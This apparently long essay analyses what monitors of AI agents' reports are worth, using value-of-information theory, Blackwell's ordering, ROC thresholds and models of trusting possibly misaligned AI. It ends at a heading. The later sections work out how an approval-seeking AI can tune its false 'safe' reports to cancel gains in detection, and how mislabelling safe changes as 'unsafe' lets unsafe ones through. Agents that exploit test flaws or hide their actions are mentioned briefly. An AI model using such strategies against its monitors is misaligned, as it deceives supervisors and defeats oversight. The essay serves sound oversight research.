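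Most real monitors raise false alarms. Suppose *f* = 0.1, and start from *q* = 0.1, where the monitor is useless. The monitor is worth nothing with A until *q* passes 0.55, and nothing with the agent she trusts at 0.8 until *q* passes 0.25, because below those values she would approve even the flagged changes. It gains value immediately only with B. So when flags can be wrong, the first improvements in detection are worth something only to a supervisor who starts at or very near her threshold. A high detection rate doesn't guarantee that a monitor is useful either. When only 1% of reports were false, the supervisor with a threshold of 1/2 approved even the flagged changes, so the monitor was worth nothing to her even though *q* was 0.9.

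Chade and Schlee extend the theorem to infinitely many states and signals. They also replace the condition on actions, which depends on both the person and the information, with separate conditions on each. The person must have a unique best action that changes continuously with her beliefs, and the information must make her posterior approach her prior as *θ* goes to zero. They call their conditions strong and show by example that the result can fail when one of them doesn't hold. But they conclude that nonconcavities are hard to rule out in any general model.

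De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, give a condition that doesn't depend on the decision maker. If the average distance between posterior and prior, divided by *θ*, tends to zero as *θ* does, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value whatever the decision maker's preferences. If the limit is positive, then under general assumptions some payoff function gives that first amount a positive marginal value. For A with *f* = 0, the average distance is 4*q*/9, so the ratio is 4/9 and some supervisor should value the first small amount of detection, as the one with a threshold of 1/4 does.

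### When the first unit is worth the most

Approving or rejecting is an all-or-nothing choice. Suppose instead that the AI reports how much memory a program will need, and the supervisor decides how much to reserve. Her loss is the square of the difference between what she reserves and what the program needs. After hearing the report, her belief about the need is a normal distribution with precision *τ*₀ (one over the variance). The monitor gives her an independent estimate with normally distributed error and precision *τ*.

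Her best choice is the mean of her belief, so her expected loss is the variance. The two precisions add up, which means that the monitor lowers this loss from 1/*τ*₀ to 1/(*τ*₀ + *τ*). Its value is the difference:

1/τ₀ − 1/(τ₀ + τ) = τ / (τ₀(τ₀ + τ))

With *τ*₀ = 1, the first unit of precision is worth 0.50, the second 0.17 and the third 0.08. The value curve has no flat region, because almost every estimate changes the amount she reserves at least slightly.

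De Lara and Gossner call such a decision maker "flexible" and use an insurance example to show how she differs from the others. A person learns that her probability of a loss is higher or lower than she thought by a small amount *ε*. If she is well below the risk at which she would buy insurance, the news is worth nothing to her. If she is exactly undecided about buying, its value is proportional to *ε*. If she already has insurance and only adjusts how much, its value is proportional to *ε*². Agent A's supervisor resembles the person who doesn't insure, and B's resembles the undecided one.

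The memory example and the theorem describe the same information in different units. This is why they seem to conflict, even though the decision maker is flexible, as Chade and Schlee's conditions require. An estimate with a small precision *τ* moves her belief by an amount of order √*τ*, which is much larger than *τ*. Chade and Schlee compare this with an observation equal to *θ* times the state plus noise of fixed variance. That observation has precision *θ*², so with *τ*₀ = 1 its value is *θ*²/(1 + *θ*²), which has zero slope at *θ* = 0.

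Changing the units doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor cares about value minus cost, and the change relabels both. Chade and Schlee show that if a purchase fails to have a single well-behaved optimum in one set of units, it fails in all of them. In practice, then, the supervisor needs to know how fast precision grows with spending. If her money buys independent estimates of equal quality, precision grows in proportion to spending, and in the memory example she gets the most for the first dollar. That doesn't hold for independent estimates in general. Chade and Schlee construct a payoff for which the value of such estimates accelerates without limit as their number grows. They also cite Moscarini and Smith's proof that with finitely many states and actions the marginal value must eventually fall.

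Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the nonconcavity disappears when the amount of information is measured in a natural way. He measures it by how far posteriors lie from the prior on average, under a suitable notion of distance. One such measure is the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For each amount, he gives the decision maker the signal that is best for her decision. Under these assumptions, the value of information is concave in its amount, and the first small amount has a strictly positive marginal value.

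In his proof, a coin toss decides whether a person gets the best signal for a small amount of information or the best signal for a large amount. On average, both the amount she receives and its value are halfway between those of the two signals. The best signal for the halfway amount must do at least as well, so the value curve can't fall below a straight line between any two of its points. The colleague who checks a share *c* of A's reports, and records which ones, provides a mixture of this kind. Each report gets a perfect check with probability *c* and no check otherwise, so the value of his checking has no flat region.

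Whitmeyer also considers the opposite case, where the person gets the worst signal for each amount of information. With finitely many actions, a small enough amount is then worth nothing for almost every prior. So the shape of the value curve depends on how much the supervisor can choose the kind of evidence she gets. If she can decide what to check and see a record of it, Whitmeyer's favourable case is the better guide. If she can only make a given classifier somewhat more sensitive, I expect her situation to be closer to the one Radner and Stiglitz describe.

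### Paying for precision

Suppose again that *f* = 0, and that a monitor with detection rate *q* costs 0.5*q*² per change, in the same units as the payoff. The supervisor of B buys precision until its marginal cost, *q*, equals its marginal value, 1/3, so she chooses *q* = 1/3. The monitor is worth 0.11 to her and costs 0.06.

The supervisor of A buys nothing, because at every positive detection rate the monitor costs more than it is worth to her. Above *q* = 0.5 her marginal value is 2/3, which equals the marginal cost at *q* = 2/3, but a monitor with that detection rate is worth only 0.11 to her and costs 0.22. At *q* = 1 it is worth 0.33 and costs 0.50.

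As precision becomes cheaper, B's supervisor gradually buys more of it. At a cost of *q*²/3 she buys *q* = 0.5, and at *q*²/6 she buys a perfect monitor. A's supervisor buys nothing until the cost falls below *q*²/3, then switches straight to a perfect monitor. Radner and Stiglitz pointed out that their theorem has this consequence, that demand for information can jump as its price changes and nobody buys a small quantity.

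This is a problem for anyone who wants to try monitoring cheaply before committing to it. A trial of a weak monitor on an agent like A would show no improvement in decisions, whether or not a strong monitor would be worth its cost. The trial would be more informative if it were used to estimate *q* and *f*, which could then be used to calculate what a better monitor would be worth.

### How trust changes the monitor's value

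Suppose the supervisor thinks the agent is honest with probability *λ* and otherwise behaves like A. She has a monitor with *q* = 0.75 and *f* = 0.

| Probability *λ* that the agent is honest | Value of the report alone | Value of the monitor | Value of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

The monitor is worth most at *λ* = 0.5. An agent that is equally likely to be honest or like A calls an unsafe change "safe" half of the time, just as B does, so a "safe" report from it leaves the supervisor exactly at her threshold. At *λ* = 0.8 she would approve "safe" reports without a monitor. About 13% of all changes then come with a false "safe", and the monitor's only benefit is that it catches three quarters of them. At *λ* = 0 there are many more false reports, but she would have rejected those changes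 anyway. The monitor then helps only by letting her approve some changes, and a third of those are unsafe.

With a weaker monitor, distrust can remove the value completely. At *q* = 0.25, the monitor is worth nothing if *λ* is below 1/3.

Precision also protects the supervisor from the consequences of misjudging *λ*. If *q* is at least 0.5, the best policy at every *λ* is to approve unflagged "safe" reports and reject the rest, so she makes the right decisions even if she badly misjudges the agent's honesty. But with *q* = 0.25, if she puts *λ* at 0.8 and the agent is actually A, she approves everything unflagged and does worse by 1/6 per change than if she had rejected every change.

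The report can thus raise or lower the monitor's value. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *All Substitution Is Local* that one source of information can lower the value of another only if it can move the person's belief across a decision threshold. If every belief the source can produce calls for the same action, the source is worthless alone, but it may raise the other's value and cannot lower it.

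The monitor here could be a test suite that fails an unsafe change with probability 0.75 and never fails a safe one. With no report, the test suite is worth 0.17. B's report never moves the supervisor past her threshold and is worth nothing alone, but it raises the value of the tests to 0.25. A report from an agent trusted at 0.8 does move her past the threshold, and it lowers the value of the tests to 0.10. Shah and colleagues point out that crossing the threshold is necessary for a report to lower the value of the tests, but not sufficient. For example, the report from the agent trusted at 0.8 raises the value of a test suite with *q* = 0.25 from zero to 0.03.

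### Relying on an AI that may be misaligned

In two recent models, no monitor checks each report, and the question is when to rely on such an AI at all. In *Friend or Foe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang consider a designer who decides which patients to treat. She gets 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for not treating. She knows what share *p* of patients need treatment, but not how their further attributes relate to that need. She chooses which of these attributes to reveal to an AI, which then reports the relation. An aligned AI tells the truth, and a misaligned one tells the most harmful lie consistent with the designer's own data.

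That consistency requirement limits the damage a misaligned AI can do. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that separates 10% of patients from the other 90%. It can't get the 90% treated, because at least half of them would have to need treatment, and the designer knows that fewer do. A misaligned AI can therefore get at most 10% of patients wrongly treated, for a payoff of −0.1 at worst, and an aligned one can get at most 10% correctly treated, for a payoff of 0.1 at best.

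The designer gives weight *α* to the worst case and 1 − *α* to the best. If fewer than a third or more than two thirds of every group of patients need treatment, caution makes the best case worse by exactly as much as it makes the worst case better. She should then reveal an attribute that could identify everyone who needs treatment if *α* is below 1/2, and reveal nothing if *α* is above 1/2.

When between one third and two thirds of patients need treatment, there is a compromise between full trust and revealing nothing. For example, if 40% need treatment, a misaligned AI that sees a 40/60 split can claim that two thirds of the larger group need treatment when none of them do. Full trust then gives −0.6 at worst and 0.4 at best. The compromise is to reveal an attribute that separates about 20% of patients, which gives −0.2 at worst and 0.2 at best. Full trust is best when *α* is below 1/3,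 the compromise is best when *α* is between 1/3 and 1/2, and revealing nothing is best when *α* is above 1/2.

In the running example, the supervisor's choice also switches at 1/2, but she is deciding on approval rather than treatment. Without a monitor, trusting a "safe" report gains her 1/3 if the agent is honest and loses her 1/3 if it is A, so she should trust the report only if *λ* is above 1/2. A monitor gives her an option besides trusting or ignoring the agent. At *λ* = 0, where she would otherwise ignore it, a monitor with *q* = 0.75 makes the agent's work worth 0.17.

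The resemblance has limits. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that *α* can stand for the probability that the AI is misaligned, but their best and worst cases also assume that the revealed attribute turns out to be as useful or as dangerous as possible.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person should hand the decision itself over to an AI. Their answer depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how close its goals are to the person's, and its *reach*, meaning which decision problems it can take on. They assume that both the person and the AI maximise expected utility and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and they acknowledge that this rarely holds for neural networks.

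For a person to prefer delegating every possible decision to an AI that shares her goals, she must "totally trust" it. This means that, for any quantity and any *t*, if she learns that the AI expects the quantity to be at least *t*, she must expect at least *t* herself. When their goals may differ, she must also agree with the AI's preferences once she knows its beliefs and goals, in the sense that if she would then strictly prefer one act to another, the AI must prefer it too. This standard is hard to meet because, like Blackwell's ordering of information sources, it covers all decision problems at once.

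Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one wrong value before he decides, but his payoff from opening the box differs from hers by +4 or −3, each with probability 1/2. If he shared her goals, delegating to him would give her 2.33 on average. With his actual goals, it gives her 1.92, which is less than she gets by deciding for herself, so she shouldn't delegate.

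In another example, the box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225, and Alice would never open it on her own. Bob can again rule out a value, but he judges payoffs by the square root of their size. Under the paper's rules, his choices earn her about 23 per box, compared with 29 if he shared her goals. He is worth using despite the misalignment, but not at the paper's fee of 50. At that fee, her expected payoff would be higher if she left the box closed, although the paper concludes that she should delegate.

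Greater reach can outweigh misalignment in the same way. If every problem the AI can take on is better for Alice than anything open to her, even an AI that tries to minimise her payoff can be worth using. Greater reach can also leave her worse off, because an AI that can do more may face problems with much worse outcomes.

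## Comparing monitors that make different errors

So far, a better monitor has mostly meant one with a higher *q* and the same *f*. In practice, a supervisor often has to choose between a monitor that catches more false reports and one that raises fewer false alarms. Which is worth more to her depends on how much she loses from each kind of mistake.

### Two monitors with the same accuracy

Monitor 1 has *q* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.40. Monitor 2 is the one from the running example, with *q* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.10. With agent A, which reports every change as "safe", 300 changes give these results:

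| | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe changes flagged | 190 | 160 |
| Unsafe changes missed | 10 | 40 |
| Safe changes flagged | 40 | 10 |
| Safe changes not flagged | 60 | 90 |
| Belief that a change is safe after no flag | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Belief that a change is safe after a flag | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Both monitors are right about 250 of the 300 changes, an accuracy of 83.3%. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, each monitor has a value of 1/6.

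Suppose instead that a wrong approval carries a loss of 5 and a wrong rejection a loss of 1. The supervisor should then approve a change only if she believes it is safe with probability at least 5/6, or about 0.83. Without a monitor she rejects all 300 changes, for a total loss of 100. Monitor 2 is worth nothing to her because its clean results raise that probability only to 0.69, so she still rejects everything. Monitor 1's clean results raise it to 0.86, so she approves the 70 unflagged changes. Ten of those are unsafe, for a loss of 50, and she rejects 40 safe changes, for a loss of 40. Her total loss falls from 100 to 90, so Monitor 1 is worth 0.033 per change.

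With the costs reversed, her threshold is 1/6 and she approves everything by default, at a cost of 200. Monitor 1 is worth nothing, because its flags lower her belief only to 0.17, just above the threshold, so she still approves the flagged changes. Monitor 2's flags lower it to 0.06, so she rejects the changes it flags. Her cost falls to 90, which makes Monitor 2 worth about 0.37 per change.

In general, Monitor 1 is worth more if a wrong approval is between 1 and 6 times as bad as a wrong rejection, and Monitor 2 is worth more if a wrong approval is between 1/16 and 1 times as bad. Neither monitor is worth anything outside those ranges, so a supervisor for whom a wrong approval is nine times as bad should use neither.

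### Blackwell's ordering

Some monitors are better than others whatever the stakes. By Blackwell's theorem, one monitor is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem exactly when someone could reproduce the second monitor's output by adding noise to the first's. The noise may depend on what the first monitor shows, but not on the true state. Statisticians call the noisy version a *garbling*.

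One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. A supervisor with the first monitor can add the noise herself and then do whatever she would have done with the second, so she can't be worse off. Conversely, if no garbling of the first monitor reproduces the second, the second must be worth more in some decision problem. The proof uses the set of average payoffs, one for each state, that a supervisor can achieve with the first monitor. Because this set is convex, a line or plane separates it from any point outside it that she could achieve with the second monitor. The slope gives the weights on the states for which the second monitor does better.

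Blackwell proved the equivalence for two states in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with extending it to any experiment with finitely many outcomes, and then removed that restriction. *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a lecture from QuantEcon's online economics course, adds a third equivalent condition, that the better monitor spreads the posteriors further from the prior. Checking this at one prior that gives every state some probability is enough, so the ranking doesn't depend on how common unsafe changes are.

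With two states and two outcomes, one monitor Blackwell-dominates another exactly when its two posteriors lie on or outside the other's. Monitor 1's posteriors are 0.17 after a flag and 0.86 after a clean result, and Monitor 2's are 0.06 and 0.69, so neither dominates. Monitor 1 provides stronger evidence than Monitor 2 when the result is clean, but weaker evidence when it is a flag.

A higher detection rate can come from noise alone. Flagging a quarter of Monitor 2's clean reports at random would raise *q* to 0.85 and *f* to 0.325. The resulting monitor would catch more false reports than Monitor 2 but would never be worth more. A monitor with *q* = 0.93 and *f* = 0.11 would be at least as valuable as Monitor 1 in every decision, although it would miss more false reports. Flagging about a third of its clean reports at random would raise its false-alarm rate to Monitor 1's 0.40 and its detection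 rate to just over 0.95.

### Choosing the alarm setting

If a monitor produces a score, each alarm threshold gives a pair (*f*, *q*). Together the pairs form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from (0, 0), where the monitor flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. The curve normally gets flatter as *f* rises, because the monitor flags the most suspicious reports first.

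Let a wrong approval cost *x* and a wrong rejection cost *y*, and let *μ* be the share of agent A's reports that are true. If the supervisor rejects what the monitor flags and approves the rest, her expected cost per report is

C = μyf + (1 − μ)x(1 − q)

A small increase in *f* adds *μy* times that increase to the cost of false alarms. It also raises *q* by the slope of the curve, *q*′(*f*), times the increase in *f*, which saves (1 − *μ*)*x* times as much in misses. The best setting is where the two effects cancel:

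q′(f) = μy / ((1 − μ)x)

The numerator of the right-hand side is the loss from a false alarm multiplied by the probability that a report is true, and the denominator is the loss from a miss multiplied by the probability that the report is false.

Suppose Monitor 2 is one setting of a classifier for which the odds of flagging a false report are always 36 times the odds of flagging a true one. Its curve is *q* = 36*f*/(1 + 35*f*), with slope 36/(1 + 35*f*)². The best settings for agent A are then:

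| Wrong approval : wrong rejection | Best slope | Best *f* | Best *q* | Value at best setting | Value as Monitor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 : 1 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.077 | 0 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| 1 : 5 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.372 | 0.367 |

When wrong approvals are the more serious mistake, the classifier looks useless at Monitor 2's setting, but at its best setting it is worth more than Monitor 1. At *f* = 0.40 it has *q* = 0.96, so it can detect more than Monitor 1 at the same false-alarm rate. The classifier's score therefore dominates Monitor 1 in Blackwell's ordering, even though Monitor 2 doesn't. Unranked pairs are very common, because for any two different settings of this classifier, neither dominates the other. A flag is always stronger evidence at the stricter setting, and a clean result is always stronger evidence at the looser one.

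The slope at a given score is the likelihood of that score for a false report divided by its likelihood for a true one. Under the formula, the operator therefore flags a report exactly when its score puts the supervisor's belief below her decision threshold. She then does as well seeing only the flag as she would seeing the score, but a colleague with different costs would do worse with only the flag.

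The best setting also depends on how common false reports are. If 1% of reports are false and both mistakes are equally bad, the best slope is 99. This classifier's curve is never steeper than 36, so the operator should turn the alarm off. If a wrong approval is nine times as bad as the other mistake, the best slope is 11, and the operator should accept a detection rate of only 0.46 to keep *f* at 0.02.

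The same calculation applies to Anthropic's two-step classifier, whose second pass lowers the detection rate by 1.28 percentage points for each percentage point it takes off the false alarm rate. If one action in a thousand were overeager, the second pass would be worth using as long as missing such an action were less than about 780 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Both detection rates are uncertain, so the 780 is a rough figure.

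### When a flag leads to a restart

A flag may lead to a restart instead of a rejection, as in the problem that Jain and Vedam study. Let *w* be the probability that the current attempt would succeed if left to run, and *r* the probability that a fresh attempt would succeed with the remaining budget. Here *q* is the probability of flagging an attempt that would fail, and *f* the probability of flagging one that would succeed. Compared with letting every attempt run, following the flags changes the success rate by

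G = (1 − w)qr − wf(1 − r)

The first term counts failures that a restart turns into successes, and the second counts successes lost by restarting. The gain is positive only if *r* is larger than the share of flags that are wrong.

In the example of a 90%-accurate monitor, *w* = 0.5, *q* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, so G = 0.5*r* − 0.05. This gives the 5-point loss at *r* = 0 and the 35-point gain at *r* = 0.8.

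The 35 points overstate the monitor's contribution. At *r* = 0.8, the operator could gain 30 points with no monitor by restarting every attempt, so the monitor adds only 5. At *r* = 0, an operator who knew that restarts never work would ignore the flags and lose nothing. The monitor's advantage over the best policy without a monitor is largest at *r* = 0.5, where it adds 20 points.

Jain and Vedam also ran a coding agent 194 times on 19 selected issues from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. They first tested a simple alarm that restarts any attempt that hasn't succeeded after 16 of its 30 calls to the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the alarm raised the success rate on seven issues from 82.9% to 85.1%, but this gain came entirely from one failed attempt on one issue. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, which often needed more than 16 calls, it cut the success rate from 68.6% to 26.3%.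 The alarm brought no improvement on the other 12 issues.

They then used 130 of the runs to test whether continuing or restarting was better at six points in the attempt, for each issue and model. In 103 of these 156 comparisons, at least one attempt was still running. They certified an answer only if the confidence intervals for the two success rates didn't overlap, and they made the intervals wide enough to hold for all 156 comparisons at once with 95% confidence. The intervals overlapped in all 103 comparisons, so they certified no answer for any of them.

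None of the comparisons could have passed, because there were only five attempts for each issue and model. Even if all five restarts had succeeded and all five continued attempts had failed, the intervals would have been about 15–100% and 0–85%, which overlap. Results that extreme would need at least 14 attempts on each side to produce intervals that don't overlap. The audit is therefore not evidence that restarting and continuing are equally good.

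Although the study is small, it shows that a restart rule chosen for one model can do serious harm with another. The loss with DeepSeek was large, with a 95% interval from 18 to 69 points. The study can't show how often restarts help in general, because it covers selected issues from one library. It also doesn't test a monitor that reads the agent's work, because the alarm depends only on the number of calls.

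### Checking more than once

Suppose the supervisor can run a monitor twice on each change, with independent errors, and a wrong approval is again five times as bad as a wrong rejection. Monitor 2 is then worth more than Monitor 1 (0.14 versus 0.11), which reverses the earlier order. One clean result from Monitor 2 wasn't enough for her to approve a change, but two raise her belief to 0.91, which is enough.

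If a wrong approval costs 20 times as much, Monitor 1 does better with two checks and Monitor 2 does better with three. For any given costs, Monitor 2 does better once there are enough checks, because in the long run each extra check cuts the expected cost of mistakes by about 29% with Monitor 2 and about 21% with Monitor 1. But no number of checks makes Monitor 2 better for all costs. A run of *n* clean results multiplies the odds that a change is safe by 12ⁿ with Monitor 1 and by only 4.5ⁿ with Monitor 2, so whatever *n* is, some wrong approvals are costly enough that only Monitor 1 could justify the risk.

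Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, study when repeated use does produce a ranking for all decisions. One monitor dominates another *in large samples* if, beyond some number of independent observations, it is at least as valuable in every decision problem. With two states, they show that apart from borderline cases this happens exactly when the monitor has higher *Rényi divergences*, which measure how different its outputs are in the two states. If outcome *y* has probability *P*(*y*) in one state and *P*′(*y*) in the other, the divergence of order *t* is

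Rₜ = (1/(t − 1)) log Σᵧ P(y)ᵗ P′(y)¹⁻ᵗ

for *t* ≠ 1, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log likelihood ratio, at *t* = 1. The comparison must hold for every positive *t*, and also with the two states swapped. The divergences of independent checks add up, so the number of checks doesn't affect the comparison.

As *t* grows, *R*ₜ approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio the monitor can produce. For two monitors that either flag or don't flag, comparing these largest ratios in both directions is the same as comparing their posteriors in Blackwell's test. If neither monitor dominates the other after one check, neither will after any number of repeated checks.

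Monitors that give scores are different. In an example adapted from Mu and colleagues, one monitor flags half of the true reports and 63% of the false ones. Another gives true reports scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and gives false reports higher scores on average. If true and false reports are equally common, a supervisor with one check per report can judge 56.5% of them correctly using the flagging monitor and 56.25% using the scoring monitor. With enough independent checks, however, the scoring monitor is more valuable in every decision.

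### More than two states

A supervisor may need to know what kind of fault a change has as well as whether it has one. With three states, such as no fault and two kinds of fault, it is much harder for one monitor to dominate another. Blackwell considers a check that never flags in the first state, flags half the time in the second and always flags in the third. This check dominates another two-outcome check only if the other check's flag rate in the second state is exactly the average of its rates in the first and third. So it doesn't dominate a nearly useless check with flag rates of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.56.

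Mu and colleagues conjectured that a version of their conditions would be enough for large-sample dominance with any number of states. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, disproves this with two monitors of an AI agent. The agent may be honest, or it may deviate from its instructions in one of two ways, for example by exploiting a flaw in its tests or by hiding what it does. Each monitor gives a low or a high reading, and the probabilities of a low reading are:

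| Agent's behaviour | Sharp monitor | Blunt monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First deviation | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Second deviation | 4/5 | 11/15 |

The sharp monitor is better at distinguishing any two of these behaviours, and it satisfies every condition in the conjecture. But Liu proves that, for any number of readings, there is some decision in which the blunt monitor is worth more.

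Whether to audit after a single reading is one such decision. Suppose the three behaviours are equally likely, and the supervisor gets 2 for letting an honest agent continue, 1 for auditing a deviating one and 0 otherwise. The sharp monitor gives a low reading with probability 1/2 whether the agent is honest or deviating, because the probabilities for the two deviations, 1/5 and 4/5, average to 1/2. She learns nothing about honesty from one reading, so she gets 2/3 on average, the same as without a monitor. With the blunt monitor, a low reading is slightly more likely if the agent is deviating, so she audits after a low reading and gets 32/45 on average, or about 0.71.

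With two readings, the order reverses in this decision. The sharp monitor gives 0.79 and the blunt one 0.73, because two matching readings from the sharp monitor suggest a deviation.

The proof that the blunt monitor is always better in some cases uses a run of *n* high readings from it. The first deviation is (6/5)ⁿ times as likely as honest behavior to produce this run, and the second is (8/15)ⁿ times as likely. The product of these two ratios is (16/25)ⁿ. Every sequence of *n* readings from the sharp monitor also has a pair of ratios with this product. Imitating the blunt monitor's run would require mixing sequences from the sharp one, but mixing different pairs with the same product gives average ratios with a larger product. A single sharp sequence would therefore need exactly the same two ratios as the blunt monitor's run. If that sequence had *m* high readings, 4²ᵐ would have to equal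 9ⁿ, which is impossible because one is a power of 2 and the other a power of 3.

The counterexample matters more for the theory than for choosing a monitor. *Matrix majorization in large samples* (Farooq, Fritz and colleagues, 2023) had already proved a version of the conjecture that also requires the better monitor to be strictly ahead in certain limiting cases. Liu's two monitors tie in one of those cases, so the counterexample doesn't contradict the theorem. By that theorem, making the sharp monitor very slightly sharper should be enough for it to dominate in large samples. *Multivariate majorization of continuous statistical experiments* (Haapasalo, 2026) extends this work to continuous signals such as scores.

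Liu also calculates how much a penalty could deter deviations if a single low reading from the blunt monitor during a block of tasks triggered a restriction. The formulas fit this rule, although the text says the other reading triggers the restriction. The calculation doesn't account for the low readings that honest agents also get. In a block of five tasks, an honest agent would face a restriction 97% of the time and an agent using the first deviation 92% of the time, so the penalty wouldn't deter that deviation.

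Another of Liu's results matters more in practice because it applies to monitors that try to name the fault. Suppose a strong monitor identifies fault 1 with probability 0.4 and fault 2 with probability 0.8, while a weak one does so with probabilities 0.39 and 0.1. Otherwise, both report at random, with a 10% chance of "no fault" and a 45% chance of each fault. The strong monitor is better at diagnosing both faults, but it doesn't dominate the weak one.

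For example, suppose that fault 1, fault 2 and no fault are equally likely, and that the loss is 3.2 from an unnecessary audit, 2 from missing fault 1 and 1 from missing fault 2. No report from the strong monitor would justify an audit, so that monitor is worth nothing. A report of "fault 1" from the weak monitor would justify one, and the weak monitor is worth about 0.10 per case. This is because an audit would catch either fault, and fault 2 remains quite possible after the weak monitor reports fault 1 but is very unlikely after the strong monitor does.

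## When the AI adapts its reports to the monitor

Better detection always helped agent B's supervisor because B called half of the unsafe changes "safe" regardless of the monitor. But an AI that gains from approval has a reason to change that share when the monitor changes, which can cancel the whole benefit of better detection.

The standard model is *Bayesian persuasion*, in which a sender commits to a reporting rule before learning the state, and a receiver who knows the rule acts on the report. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Three defendants in ten are guilty, so the judge would convict 30% of them all if the investigation always found the truth. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and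 3/7 of the innocent ones. Half of those incriminated are then guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. For the same reason, an AI that always wants approval would behave exactly like agent B in the running example. The supervisor would approve 2/3 of all changes and be right no more often than if she ignored the reports.

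### The critical detection rate

Min and Ederer add a monitor to this model. The AI reports "safe" or "unsafe", and the words have their literal meaning. The monitor flags a false report with probability *q* and never flags a true one. The AI wants approval in both states. A flag reveals the true state to the supervisor but carries no other penalty. Both the AI and the supervisor know *q*, and the supervisor also knows the AI's reporting rule. If she is indifferent, she approves.

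Suppose the AI reports every safe change as "safe" and does the same with a share *u* of the unsafe ones. With prior *μ* and threshold *t*, the supervisor approves an unflagged "safe" if

μ / (μ + (1 − μ)u(1 − q)) ≥ t

which is the same as

u(1 − q) ≤ μ(1 − t) / (t(1 − μ))

The left side of the second inequality is the share of unsafe changes that the AI gets past the monitor. The right side is the largest share the supervisor can tolerate before she stops trusting unflagged reports, and it doesn't depend on *q*. In the running example it is 1/2. The AI gets the most approvals by going right up to this limit, so it sets *u* = 0.5/(1 − *q*). That gives 1/2 without a monitor and 2/3 at *q* = 0.25. At *q* = 0.5 it reaches 1, and the AI has turned from agent B into agent A. It has no more unsafe changes left to misreport, so it can't make up for any further improvement in the same way. In general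 this happens at the critical detection rate

q* = 1 − μ(1 − t) / (t(1 − μ))

Over 300 changes, the AI makes 100 false reports without a monitor, 133 at *q* = 0.25 and 200 at *q* = 0.5. The monitor flags 0, 33 and 100 of them, so 100 get through in each case. The supervisor approves those 100 unsafe changes along with the 100 safe ones, and she is right about 2/3 of all changes at every detection rate up to 0.5. An operator who counted correct flags would think the monitor was becoming more useful as *q* rose.

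Up to the critical rate, a colleague with different stakes who reads the same reports and flags also gains nothing from the better monitor, because any reader still ends up with a belief of 1/2 for two thirds of the changes and 0 for the rest.

The critical rate is higher when wrong approvals are more serious. If a wrong approval is five times as bad as a wrong rejection, *q*\* is 0.9, and if it is nine times as bad, *q*\* is about 0.94. A supervisor whose prior is close to her threshold has a much lower critical rate. With a prior of 0.45 and a threshold of 1/2, *q*\* is 0.18.

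### Why it can pay to call a safe change unsafe

Above the critical rate, the AI could keep reporting "safe" every time. If 300 of 900 changes are safe and the monitor has *q* = 0.75, the supervisor would then approve the 300 safe changes and the 150 unsafe ones that the monitor missed. Min and Ederer show that the AI gets more approvals if it also misreports some of the safe changes.

If the AI calls a safe change "unsafe" and the monitor flags the report, the AI loses nothing, because the flag shows that the change is safe and the supervisor approves it. If the monitor misses the false report, the supervisor can't distinguish it from a true "unsafe" report, and approves all changes with unflagged "unsafe" reports as long as at least half of them are safe. The AI can then get some unsafe changes approved by truthfully reporting them as "unsafe", since the monitor never flags true reports.

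Let *x* be the number of safe changes that the AI calls "unsafe", and *y* the number of unsafe changes that it calls "unsafe". The monitor misses a quarter of the first group, so *y* can be at most *x*/4. The other 300 − *x* safe changes must be at least as numerous as the false "safe" reports that the monitor misses, which number (600 − *y*)/4. The AI goes to both limits, which gives *x* = 160 and *y* = 40:

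| | "Safe", no flag | "Safe", flag | "Unsafe", no flag | "Unsafe", flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe changes | 140 | 0 | 40 | 120 |
| Unsafe changes | 140 | 420 | 40 | 0 |
| Supervisor's decision | Approve | Reject | Approve | Approve |

The supervisor approves 480 changes, 30 more than she would with agent A, and the extra 30 are all unsafe. She is right about 720 of the 900 changes, compared with 750 with agent A.

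For any *q* above *q*\*, the same two conditions give the probability *s* that the AI reports a safe change as "safe" and the probability 1 − *u* that it reports an unsafe change as "unsafe":

s = (1 − q) / (q(2 − q)) × (1/(1 − q*) − (1 − q))

1 − u = (1 − q)(q − q*) / (q(2 − q))

The AI's honesty about unsafe changes first rises with *q* and then falls, and in the running example it never exceeds 7%. It falls because a nearly perfect monitor would catch almost every safe change that the AI calls "unsafe". The unflagged "unsafe" reports would then contain too few safe changes to hide the unsafe ones. As *q* approaches 1, the AI lies almost always, whether the change is safe or unsafe, and the supervisor can work out the truth from the flags.

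### What detection is worth when the AI adapts

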